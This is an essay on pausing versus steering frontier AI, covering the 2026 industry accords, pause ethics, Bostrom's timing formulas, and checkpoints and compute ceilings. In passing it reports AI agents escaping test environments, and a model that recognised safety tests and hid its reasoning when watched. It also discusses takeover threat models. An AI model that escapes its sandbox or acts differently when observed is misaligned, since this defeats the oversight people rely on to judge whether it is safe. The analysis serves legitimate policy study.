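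The plaintiffs have a precedent in a 1978 case, in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court held that this was no defence. But the plaintiffs still have to prove that an agreement exists, and it is not obvious that executives make one by publicly praising a rival's essay. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." If the plaintiffs are right, each company can lawfully slow down only by acting alone, which the companies say they cannot risk.

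### Washington's accord and the talks with China

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. The commitments announced under it do not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

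US officials met representatives of six signers of the AI accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Each should also announce by then how it will check that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board should also have met by then to review the company's compliance. In early December, none of these deadlines had passed, so it was too early to tell whether the companies would meet them. An auditor would create a record that outsiders might later use to check a pause.

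The Chinese government has responded to American alarm by agreeing to talk about risks. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing's statement called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Before Trump's trip to China in November, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists its aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and setting up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

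These aims do not include slowing down, and none of the companies that paused in 2026 was Chinese. Amodei puts Chinese models six to 12 months behind American ones. If all American companies paused for six weeks and Chinese companies did not, the gap would shrink by between 12 and 23 per cent. One such pause would leave the American companies ahead, but repeated pauses would eliminate their lead. China has its own reasons for distrust. Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips, and Beijing has opposed the chip restrictions since 2022. A developer that is behind also gains little from an agreement that keeps everyone in their current position.

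A channel for reporting incidents would not slow AI development either, but two governments that have never told each other about an accident are unlikely to let each other's inspectors into their data centres. After the November meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

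## Whether AI progress should be halted

Step 5 of the argument is that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Philosophers usually credit this principle, "ought implies can", to Immanuel Kant. If a permanent worldwide halt to AI is impossible, nobody does wrong by failing to bring it about.

Even if AI cannot be stopped for ever, other duties remain. A lifeguard who can reach only two of five drowning swimmers still ought to reach those two. Similarly, governments might still have a duty to delay AI, or to work for an agreement that would let them do more, and an engineer can always refuse to take part. If nobody knows whether an agreement is possible, people may have a duty to find out by trying. These lesser duties are easy to miss because, as Grace describes, people tend to assume that gaining time is worth nothing unless they can stall AI for ever.

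The principle is also a poor excuse for people who caused the impossibility. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagined that Adams promises to meet Brown at six o'clock but goes to the cinema at five. By six he cannot get there, but it still seems true that he ought to be there. Some philosophers reply that Adams's only wrong was going to the cinema. On either view he has done something wrong, and perhaps a company has too if it helps to start a race and then says nobody can stop it.

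### A loss nobody can reverse

The case for stopping depends on four premises: a disaster caused by superintelligence would be final, such a disaster is likely enough to worry about, people can get most of what they want without taking the risk, and governments can enforce a limit.

Jonas built his ethics of caution on the first premise. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that when a technology could lead to either bliss or ruin, people should give more weight to the forecast of ruin. According to Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he held that nobody may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole". Nobody owns the future of humanity the way a person owns their savings, so nobody has the right to gamble with it. The word "essence" extends the rule beyond extinction to gambles that could leave people alive but kept by machines as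 well-treated pets.

Jonas allowed, as an exception, that a statesman may risk his country's existence to save it from destruction, but never just to make it richer or happier. He thought technology usually aims at improvement, which people can live without.

His rule gives no clear answer when both choices could end in ruin. A permanent halt might leave people without the means to stop a terrible pandemic, or it might require a world government that nobody could remove. Someone who fears ruin either way has to ask which choice is more likely to cause it.

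Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought similar fears to a large audience of technologists in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He worried that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could copy themselves, so that a single mistake might spread without limit. He thought that these technologies, unlike nuclear bombs, might need only knowledge. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Dixon, in *Manifest Technology*, reported that Joy meant this to be voluntary.

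Frontier AI has so far been more like the atomic bomb than the technologies Joy described, because it needs scarce chips. Governments could therefore restrict equipment without restricting most knowledge, which would make AI easier to give up than those technologies.

### Whether people could keep control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can reward a system for what it does but cannot choose the goals it develops. Evolution favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy. A superintelligence might develop goals just as far from its makers' intentions. Whatever its goals, it could use energy and materials that people need, and it would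 be able to take them. People could not learn from this failure, as engineers usually do, because no one would survive it.

Amodei distrusts this kind of reasoning. In his January 2026 essay, he wrote that people who don't build AI every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how easily "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. Häggström quotes this passage in *Full speed ahead!* and replies that if work inside AI companies has shown Amodei why the prediction will fail, he should share the details with everyone else.

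The incidents of 2026 support parts of both views. AI agents escaped from their test environments and did things nobody had asked for, which fits the book's account of how training goes wrong, but their developers could still shut them down. The case for stopping doesn't require near certainty of disaster, since few people would board an aircraft with a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

Aguirre argues that people would lose control even if the machines were benevolent. A system that always obeyed would carry out harmful orders, and one that refused them would be overruling people. If a company did build a perfectly obedient superintelligence, rival governments would see it as a threat to their existence and have strong reasons to steal or destroy it. Aguirre expects this to end in war, in several enemies having such systems, or in one group ruling the others. He mentions that rivals could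 instead share control of a single system, but he sees no institution that could make this work.

### Limits on computing power

Aguirre thinks people could have most of AI's benefits without running these risks. He regards cures, longer lives and fusion power as almost entirely good, and expects weaker systems to provide much of this, though more slowly. He considers other technologies that people hope superintelligence will bring, such as molecular manufacturing and uploaded minds, about as dangerous as AI itself. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth as much computing power as GPT-4. It is good evidence that a specialised system can solve an important scientific problem. But getting from a protein's shape to a finished drug takes much more work, so AlphaFold doesn't show that such systems could do nearly everything people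 want.

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes two limits on computation. Developers could use no more than 10²⁷ calculations to train a model, about 50 times as many as GPT-4 took, and could run it at no more than 10²⁰ calculations a second. To help enforce these limits, each chip would need a regularly renewed digital licence to keep working, and could report its location and block connections to unapproved chips. The United States and China would first have to decide, each for its own reasons, that they did not want superintelligence.

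Better algorithms would weaken these limits, as they would weaken inspections. A study of image recognition that Aguirre cites found that the computing power needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate applied here, regulators would have to cut the training limit to about 1 per cent of its original level within five years to block the same system.

Yudkowsky and Soares would go much further. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such chips would need about 4,000 years to reach Aguirre's training limit. Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban research into better algorithms, which would keep the limit effective for longer but bring back Joy's restrictions on knowledge. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that their treaty has no end date,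 but that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after genetically engineered geniuses have helped to prepare for it. Their proposal is therefore closer to a very long pause than to a permanent halt.

### Pausing electricity in 1880

Some opponents of a pause compare it to pausing electricity in 1880. So many other technologies came to depend on electricity that stopping it would have stopped much of the progress that followed. These opponents expect AI to become even more important. In simple economic models, the economy grows about ten times as fast if AI can replace human workers. If growth rose from 3 to 30 per cent a year, delaying that rise by a year would leave incomes about 21 per cent lower than without the delay, for as long as the fast growth lasted.

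Electricity killed people a few at a time, so cities could learn from accidents. After a lineman died on the wires above a Manhattan street in 1889, New York had unsafe cables cut down, and electrification continued. A pause in training would also leave existing AI running. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's generation could power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth". Webb was guessing, but companies now have much better models. Still, as with electricity, stopping gets more expensive as more of the economy comes to depend on better AI, so anyone who wants to stop has a reason to do it early.

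Joy traced his unease to a 1998 meeting with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had long predicted machines more intelligent than people. In his reply to Joy, Kurzweil argued that giving up whole fields of technology would prolong disease and poverty, and that only a totalitarian government could enforce it. He also argued that it would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), another reply, called Joy's thoughts on relinquishment "unrealistic".

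Kurzweil did accept "fine-grained relinquishment", which means giving up particular dangerous technologies, such as tiny machines designed to copy themselves in the wild. A ban on superintelligence that left other AI alone would take a similar form, though Kurzweil looks forward to superintelligence. He trusted defences to keep up with most other dangers, as antivirus programs had kept computer viruses to a nuisance. But programmers could learn from many outbreaks, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second chance with superintelligence.

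### Who would gain power from a halt

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. In several, the wrong people end up with more power.

If democracies alone halted AI progress, authoritarian states could take the lead. Aguirre replies that a superintelligence nobody could control would take power from the Chinese Communist Party as surely as from the American government. An authoritarian state would therefore gain from building one only if it could control it. People who think control is likely have more reason to worry about which government builds one first. A halt that every country observed would avoid the problem, but it would need inspections that both the American and Chinese governments trusted.

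A halt could also entrench the companies that had the best models when it began, since they would no longer have to worry about newcomers overtaking them. Aguirre thinks a fixed limit might instead reduce their advantage because they could no longer win by spending more on computing power, though they would still have more money, staff and customers. Bostrom worries more that an exemption for national security would move AI work from companies to the military, where the public sees less, and increase the risk that someone would use AI to stage a coup.

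Bostrom also fears that the institutions needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. Aguirre answers that inspectors would need to monitor only a few companies and large data centres, and could measure how much computing took place without seeing the data. In 2024, the best graphics card for home computers would have taken about 1,000 years to train a model like GPT-4. But Aguirre concedes that as chips improved, the rules would apply to smaller clusters, and perhaps eventually to single chips.

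The longer a ban on AI development lasts, the more surveillance it requires. A ten-year pause might require monitoring only chip makers and large data centres, while a permanent halt could eventually require monitoring anyone with a powerful computer. If governments also banned research, they could have to monitor anyone who might develop a better algorithm.

### The price of a year

The most serious harm from delaying AI is that people will die who might have lived. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's 8 billion. If safe AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points before it could be expected to save more of the people now alive than it lost.

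Both parts of the assumption can change. AI might prevent only a share *f* of deaths, and it can prevent them only if it does not kill everyone first, which has a probability *p*. The break-even point is then

0.75 × f × (1 − p)

percentage points. It matters less whether the cures come at once. If they take 20 years to spread, a year's delay still makes every stage a year late, and the extra deaths eventually add up to about the same number, unless ordinary medicine catches up in the meantime.

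| What a person assumes | Fall in the chance of disaster that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Safe AI prevents all deaths, and *p* is close to zero | 0.75 points |
| Safe AI prevents all deaths, and *p* is 20 per cent | 0.60 points |
| Safe AI prevents half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| Safe AI prevents a tenth of all deaths | 0.08 points |
| Safe AI gives each person it saves ten more years, and a disaster costs the average person 40 | 0.19 points |

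On the first row's assumptions, a six-week stop by the whole field would lead to about 7 million more deaths, but it would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of disaster from 10 to 9.91 per cent. Nobody can measure a change that small, and experts' estimates of the danger differ by tens of percentage points. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing what someone would have to believe to support a delay than for deciding whether to delay.

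For example, suppose that the chance of disaster is 20 per cent and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting then lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, while that year's delay is as bad as a 0.6-point increase in risk. Waiting remains worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 7 per cent, which takes ten years.

### Risky surgery

Bostrom thinks people who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette forget that everyone alive is going to die anyway. He prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it arrives safely, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years. Launching it now is better than never launching it if

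(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If a safe launch would raise life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold falls to 33 per cent.

Few people have to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates the best time to wait. Let *p₀* be the chance of disaster today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m₀* the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m₁* the rate after it. The best delay in years is

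t = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no delay if the formula gives less than zero. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a wait of eight months when the risk starts at 20 per cent, and of about nine years when it starts at 50 per cent.

Eight months is far less than the ten years in the calculation above, mainly because Bostrom assumes a higher death rate. Both calculations start from the same risk and the same rate of progress. Bostrom sets the death rate at a constant 2.5 per cent a year, so that people have 40 years left on average. Only about 0.75 per cent of people actually die each year, because the world's population is young. Waiting therefore loses 2 points a year in his model, about as much as it gains, while the real loss at present is 0.6. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so his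 figure is more reasonable for delays of several decades. For short delays, it overstates the loss from waiting by a factor of more than three.

His results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. If the risk is 50 per cent and research removes only 1 per cent of it a year, launching at once is best in his basic model. But if people value each year of life 3 per cent less than the one before, the best wait is 29 years, because centuries of extra life then count for much less.

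Bostrom advises moving quickly towards a system that is ready to use, then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest at that stage, when researchers can study the system itself. Aguirre thinks it is dangerous to build a system before deciding whether it is safe, because the developers would be under enormous pressure to use it and someone might steal it. Bostrom himself notes that the leading company's lead is short, so it would have little time to pause alone.

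Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than others should. An 80-year-old American has roughly a one in 20 chance of dying within a year, so waiting a year is in her own interest only if it cuts the risk from AI by about 5 percentage points. For a healthy 20-year-old, the figure is about 0.07 percentage points. Many people in the first group also care about their grandchildren, though, and might accept worse odds for themselves to improve their grandchildren's.

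### People who do not exist yet

All these calculations leave out future generations. If we include ten future people for every person alive today, and assume that a disaster would prevent them from ever living, the break-even point for a year's delay falls from 0.75 points to about 0.07.

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that every year before humanity settles other galaxies wastes an enormous number of possible lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay would lose only a tiny share of those lives, while extinction would lose them all. He estimated that for someone who wants the greatest total happiness, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

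But waiting is also risky, because something else could destroy civilisation in the meantime. Binder (2021) weighed that danger against the risk from AI in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Roughly speaking, under his model humanity should wait as long as another year of safety work lowers the risk from AI by more than the chance that something else ends civilisation that year. If that chance were 0.1 per cent, the year's work would have to lower the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Binder was surprised to find that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent. He also found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a larger one.

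Counting future people supports a long pause much more strongly than a permanent halt. If humanity needs superintelligence to reach the stars, giving it up permanently would also waste nearly everything Bostrom hoped for in 2003. In his 2026 paper, he warns that a short pause could become a permanent ban.

That paper considers only people alive today, and Bostrom says it does not by itself support any particular policy. This disclaimer does not satisfy Häggström, who holds Bostrom responsible for publishing the half of the analysis that favours haste and leaving the other half for later. In 2016 Häggström wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking literally Bostrom's earlier claim that the tiniest reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than millions of lives. He is even more uneasy about the new paper, which could lead politicians in the opposite direction.

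### Odds and values

Some of these disputes would end if everyone agreed on the odds. Bostrom's values differ less from those in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* than the conclusions suggest. In his basic model, when the risk is 99 per cent, the best choice is to wait about 16 years if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, and never to launch if research makes no progress. Other factual disputes are over how fast safety research can progress, whether limited AI could find the cures, whether China would keep an agreement, and whether a ban would end in tyranny. Evidence could change people's minds about any of these, although some of it might arrive too late.

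Two people who both put the risk at 5 per cent can still disagree about whether future people count as much as living ones, whether machines that replaced us would be worthy heirs, and whether death is a disease to cure. Bostrom assumes that it is when he compares building superintelligence to surgery. If he is right, building it might qualify for Jonas's exception for averting a great evil. But in a 1992 essay, Jonas called mortality a blessing as well as a burden, because the old have to make room for new people who see the world with new eyes.

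Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper does not discuss whether people consent to the risk of building superintelligence. He thinks most people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and would doubt the sanity of anyone who proposed it. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but he would not require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. A lasting halt also raises the question of consent, because it would do the most harm to people with fatal illnesses, and nobody has asked for their consent.

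## What steering can do without stopping

Even people who want a halt may never get one. Step 6 of the argument is that the live question is then how to steer AI, and that higher stakes make the steering more important. The second part is true only if steering works. The worth of an effort to steer is

V = S × Δp,

where S is what is at stake and Δp is the effort's influence, meaning how much it raises the chance of a good outcome.

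Suppose 100 million lives depend on how people manage a technology, and a campaign for better rules raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points. The campaign would save 2 million lives on average. A later technology puts a billion lives at stake, but the same campaign now raises the chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points. The stakes have risen tenfold and the campaign's influence has fallen twentyfold, so it would save 1 million lives on average, half as many as before.

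People who worry about extinction often emphasise S. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes their claim that risks to human existence carry "an extraordinary moral weight". Even someone who accepts the claim has to find an effort that works. If an effort backfires, Δp is negative, and higher stakes make the mistake worse. The formula also helps decide when to act. The outcome of superintelligence matters equally whether people work on it in 2026 or 2030, so the better year is the one in which they have more influence.

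### Whether influence is high or falling

Influence may be high now partly because so few companies matter. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted only five that had been able to spend the billions of dollars a frontier model costs, and described OpenAI and Anthropic as setting the pace. The rules are also unsettled, and companies usually find it easier to accept a rule before they have built a business that breaks it. When Amodei proposed his five principles in November 2026, Congress had not yet decided whether officials could block a dangerous model.

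However, a few executives and politicians have most of this influence. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes Trump and Xi as holding the two keys to a slowdown, and both rejected Amodei's call for one in September.

People may have less influence over AI as AI systems take over AI research and make more of the decisions. METR studied Anthropic's progress and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of its recent acceleration, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* Outsiders cannot check the data behind this guess. But the technologist Ramez Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, and that each further gain will cost more. Investment may also weaken people's influence, because those who paid for AI computing power will resist rules that leave it idle. The world's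 supply of that computing power has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, by Second Thoughts' figures.

If influence halves every year, an effort made today is worth four times the same effort made two years from now. But people know less today about what to do.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

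Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) fit the description well. Chemists developed them in 1928 as a safe replacement for toxic or flammable refrigerants. Nobody knew they could damage the ozone layer until the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of it in 1974. By then, factories around the world were putting CFCs into refrigerators and spray cans.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic asked mainly for transparency in 2023 and 2024. The company expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take, so detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. He now considers the evidence undeniable, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models threaten cybersecurity. But he worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind. If Congress needs several years to pass a law and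 AI changes completely in that time, people may not know enough until it is too late to act.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that the scientists and companies who learn most about a technology often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, which gives them little reason to report honestly what they believe. Independent experts don't settle the matter either, since the paper notes that the 25th and 75th percentile forecasts of the worst risks from AI differ by a factor of about 100. The paper favours letting developers experiment freely up to a fixed limit, so that a developer that discovers a serious danger will still choose to stop before reaching it. The limit protects the public from a developer that discovers nothing or doesn't care.

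Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can correct later. For example, a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within minutes, but if it publishes the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

### Changing which technology comes first

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, so that the protective ones come first. The term comes from a 2002 paper by Bostrom, according to Nielsen (2024). *Differential technological development* observes that even someone who thinks all these technologies will eventually arrive can support this approach, because they could still arrive in a different order.

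Suppose that a dangerous ability is four years away and the protection against it is six years away, so people will be exposed for two years. If everyone worked at half speed on everything, the danger would arrive after eight years and the protection after 12, and people would be exposed for four years. But if enough researchers moved from developing the ability to developing the protection for both to take five years, nobody would be exposed, and no less research would get done. A general slowdown helps only if people use the extra time for something they weren't already doing.

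In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) look for technologies that reduce the risks from other technologies. In AI, a reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal calculations would make the model safer. Software that repairs security flaws would protect people from a model that was still dangerous. A specialised system such as AlphaFold could sometimes replace a general one. Governments and charities could pay for such work, and regulators could delay the riskier alternatives. Sandbrink and his colleagues think people can sometimes predict a technology's effects and change its timing, which may help even after a harmful technology has spread widely.

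Steering requires governments to do more than limit damage afterwards. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (2009) calls the usual approach "risk governance" and contrasts it with "innovation governance", in which society influences which technologies people develop. Markets do not do this reliably. A customer will pay for a model that writes better software, but has less reason to pay for cleaner air in public buildings, which protects everyone from a pandemic, including people who paid nothing.

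It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a way to train a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They wanted AI to do what people intended, but the method later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract hundreds of millions of users, which intensified the race. Some protections also cannot be developed before the dangerous system, since researchers may need that system to test them on.

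Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces the idea of winning safety through better defences to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in ancient China. They hoped to make wars of conquest impractical by spreading knowledge of defensive warfare and helping cities under siege. But the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a version of differential development called d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin 2025, *d/acc*). He wants people to develop technology faster, but above all technology that makes defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. He also wants protection that does not depend on a powerful central authority, which could itself become a danger.

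Buterin nevertheless wants a way to slow development if needed. Blockmedia's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Suggests Temporary Global Computing Resource Restriction* describes his "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing power by up to 99 per cent to give people time to prepare. He thought that superintelligence might arrive within five years and that better defences might not be ready by then.

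### Safety checkpoints

A checkpoint holds a model back until its developer meets a condition. It partly answers Collingridge, because legislators can set up the procedure early and leave the decision about each model until there is evidence. Rodriguez compares it to building a skyscraper, where the builders can work at their own pace but have to show that the building is safe before they add more floors. A company that can meet the condition at once loses almost no time, while one with a serious problem may have to wait for years.

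Before he set out his five principles, Amodei proposed a narrower checkpoint in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It would test models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release, but not its training or internal use.

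Checkpoints also depend on how well the tests work. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes the test, but a dangerous one recognises the test half the time and behaves well. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to

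0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 11 per cent.

A second test would reduce this to about 6 per cent if the model had the same chance of recognising it, but a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones. So a checkpoint needs a rule for what happens when the evidence is unclear. Making the company wait could turn the checkpoint into a long pause, while letting it go ahead means the checkpoint gives less protection the better a model is at hiding.

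### A ceiling on computing power

Aguirre's limit on training would stay fixed, but Rodriguez describes a ceiling that would rise slowly. This ceiling, unlike a checkpoint, takes effect before anyone has built a dangerous system.

Its effect depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose that companies would otherwise use four times as much computing power each year, and that better algorithms make it go 2.8 times as far, which matches the halving every eight months that Ho and his colleagues estimated. If ability grows with the logarithm of the two combined, as in Altman's rule of thumb, a ceiling that rises by half each year would reduce the speed of progress to

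log(1.5 × 2.8) / log(4 × 2.8) ≈ 59 per cent

of what it would have been. Even if the ceiling never rose, progress would continue at about 43 per cent of its old speed. The real effect might be larger, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, or smaller if AI systems began to find them faster.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting what companies use their chips for instead of how many they use. Companies would report how they divide their computing power, and independent auditors would check the reports. In the main example, a company cuts the share it uses to make models more capable from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent, so it could sell more while its research slowed. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping such research at 15 per cent of computing power from January 2027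 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they would use the year to set up stronger controls.

Their plan moves every chip to useful work, but progress at the frontier still slows, which shows how hard it is to separate steering from pacing. Grace also counts moving money and researchers away from dangerous projects as a way of slowing AI down.

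Governments also need something they can measure. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that a speed limit on AI improving itself would require "a speedometer nobody has built". It compares the problem to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, where other countries could detect them, but allowed them underground. The United States then carried out more tests than it had before the treaty. Inspectors could monitor chips, which are easier to count than improvements, but a limit on chips may similarly shift effort to something nobody is counting.

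### A steering wheel without brakes

Critics of step 6 object that steering is empty unless someone can stop the vehicle. Suppose a company can save *g* days by skipping a safety check, and the authorities would catch it with probability *q* and stop its work for *L* days. If the company cares only about time, it will do the check only if

qL > g.

If the check takes 30 days and the penalty is a 90-day stop, the authorities must catch at least one offender in three. If they cannot stop anyone, L is zero, and the rule affects only companies that would have done the check anyway. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily "until shared safety bars are established". Competition may end a voluntary slowdown before anyone has agreed on the standards.

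The critics also suspect that talk of steering gives companies a reason to carry on. A company can describe nearly any safety work as steering, and nobody can see what would have happened without it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced its 14-day wait. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors do not seem to have expected the wait to cost much. A company could answer the suspicion by saying in advance what evidence would make it stop, and letting outsiders judge whether that evidence had appeared.

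The usual reply is that people can change a technology's direction without changing its speed. Sandbrink and his colleagues cite low-emission energy as a precedent. From 2000 Germany guaranteed a good price for solar power, which encouraged manufacturers to build more panels and learn to make them cheaply. Panel prices fell by roughly 90 per cent in the 2010s. By 2024 wind and solar power supplied about 15 per cent of the world's electricity, up from almost nothing in 2000. This happened without a pause in electricity use, which doubled over the same period.

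Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record in 2024, because clean energy had mostly added to fossil fuels rather than replaced them. By contrast, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to limit production of CFCs, which were used in refrigerators. They later set dates for ending production, and by 2010 it had almost stopped. People kept buying refrigerators throughout, because manufacturers found substitutes and governments could ban the dangerous chemicals. If frontier AI is like carbon dioxide, safer alternatives will make the future better but will not remove the danger while companies continue to build dangerous systems.

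### Whether going slower gets further

Some people who want AI to advance as far as possible also have a reason to pace it, because people who hurry make mistakes and may lose more time repairing them than they gained. The writer Venkatesh Rao made this argument in a September 2026 essay, *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*. Its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a saying popular among soldiers.

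OpenAI's two pauses that summer and autumn took 25 days, or about 7 per cent of a year. If the company could have avoided both by working 7 per cent more slowly all year, it would have made the same progress. It actually lost less time than that, because much of its work continued during the pauses. But if a disaster led a government to stop all training for six months, the company would lose as much progress as if it had worked at half speed for a year.

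The history of jet airliners gives Rao's saying some support. The British Comet became the first jet airliner in service in 1952. Two of them broke up in the air in early 1954 after metal fatigue cracked their cabins, and the airlines stopped flying them. A redesigned Comet began crossing the Atlantic in October 1958, weeks before the Boeing 707, which outsold it many times over. But Boeing had learned from the Comet's failures, and a company that lets a reckless rival go first does well only if the rival's disaster leaves other people alive to learn from it. Rao's saying is also less persuasive to a company that expects to win the whole market before its mistakes harm it.

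### How much steering needs a pause

Some ways of steering AI would work even if nobody could stop any AI company. Governments can pay for vaccines and secure software, and researchers can choose to study how to control models instead of how to make them larger. Other ways require stopping something, but usually only a narrow set of activities.

| Way of steering | What someone must be able to stop |
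|---|---|
| Paying for protective technology | Nothing |
| Letting defenders use a model first | Its general release, for weeks or months |
| Safety checkpoints | The training, use or release of a model that has not passed |
| A ceiling on computing power | Any training run above the ceiling |
| Replacing a dangerous kind of AI with a safer one | The dangerous kind, perhaps permanently |

None of these requires governments to halt all AI research. But if step 4 means that nobody can stop anything, even for a few months, then only the first row remains possible, and step 6 greatly overstates what steering can do. If step 4 means only that a permanent worldwide halt is impossible, then checkpoints and ceilings remain possible, but so does a pause. It is therefore inconsistent to dismiss a pause because stopping is impossible and then rely on strong rules for steering.

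The ability to stop AI development has to exist before anyone needs it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks a full pause would be a blunder because AI progress would later resume from a worse position. But he expects governments to try to control the speed of AI eventually, and warns that they will adopt a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one. Employees of AI companies asked for such preparation in their July letter. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, which examines the letter, cautions against slowing AI lightly. Preparing means training auditors, agreeing on what they will measure, and deciding which official may order a stop. Companies can keep building models in the meantime.
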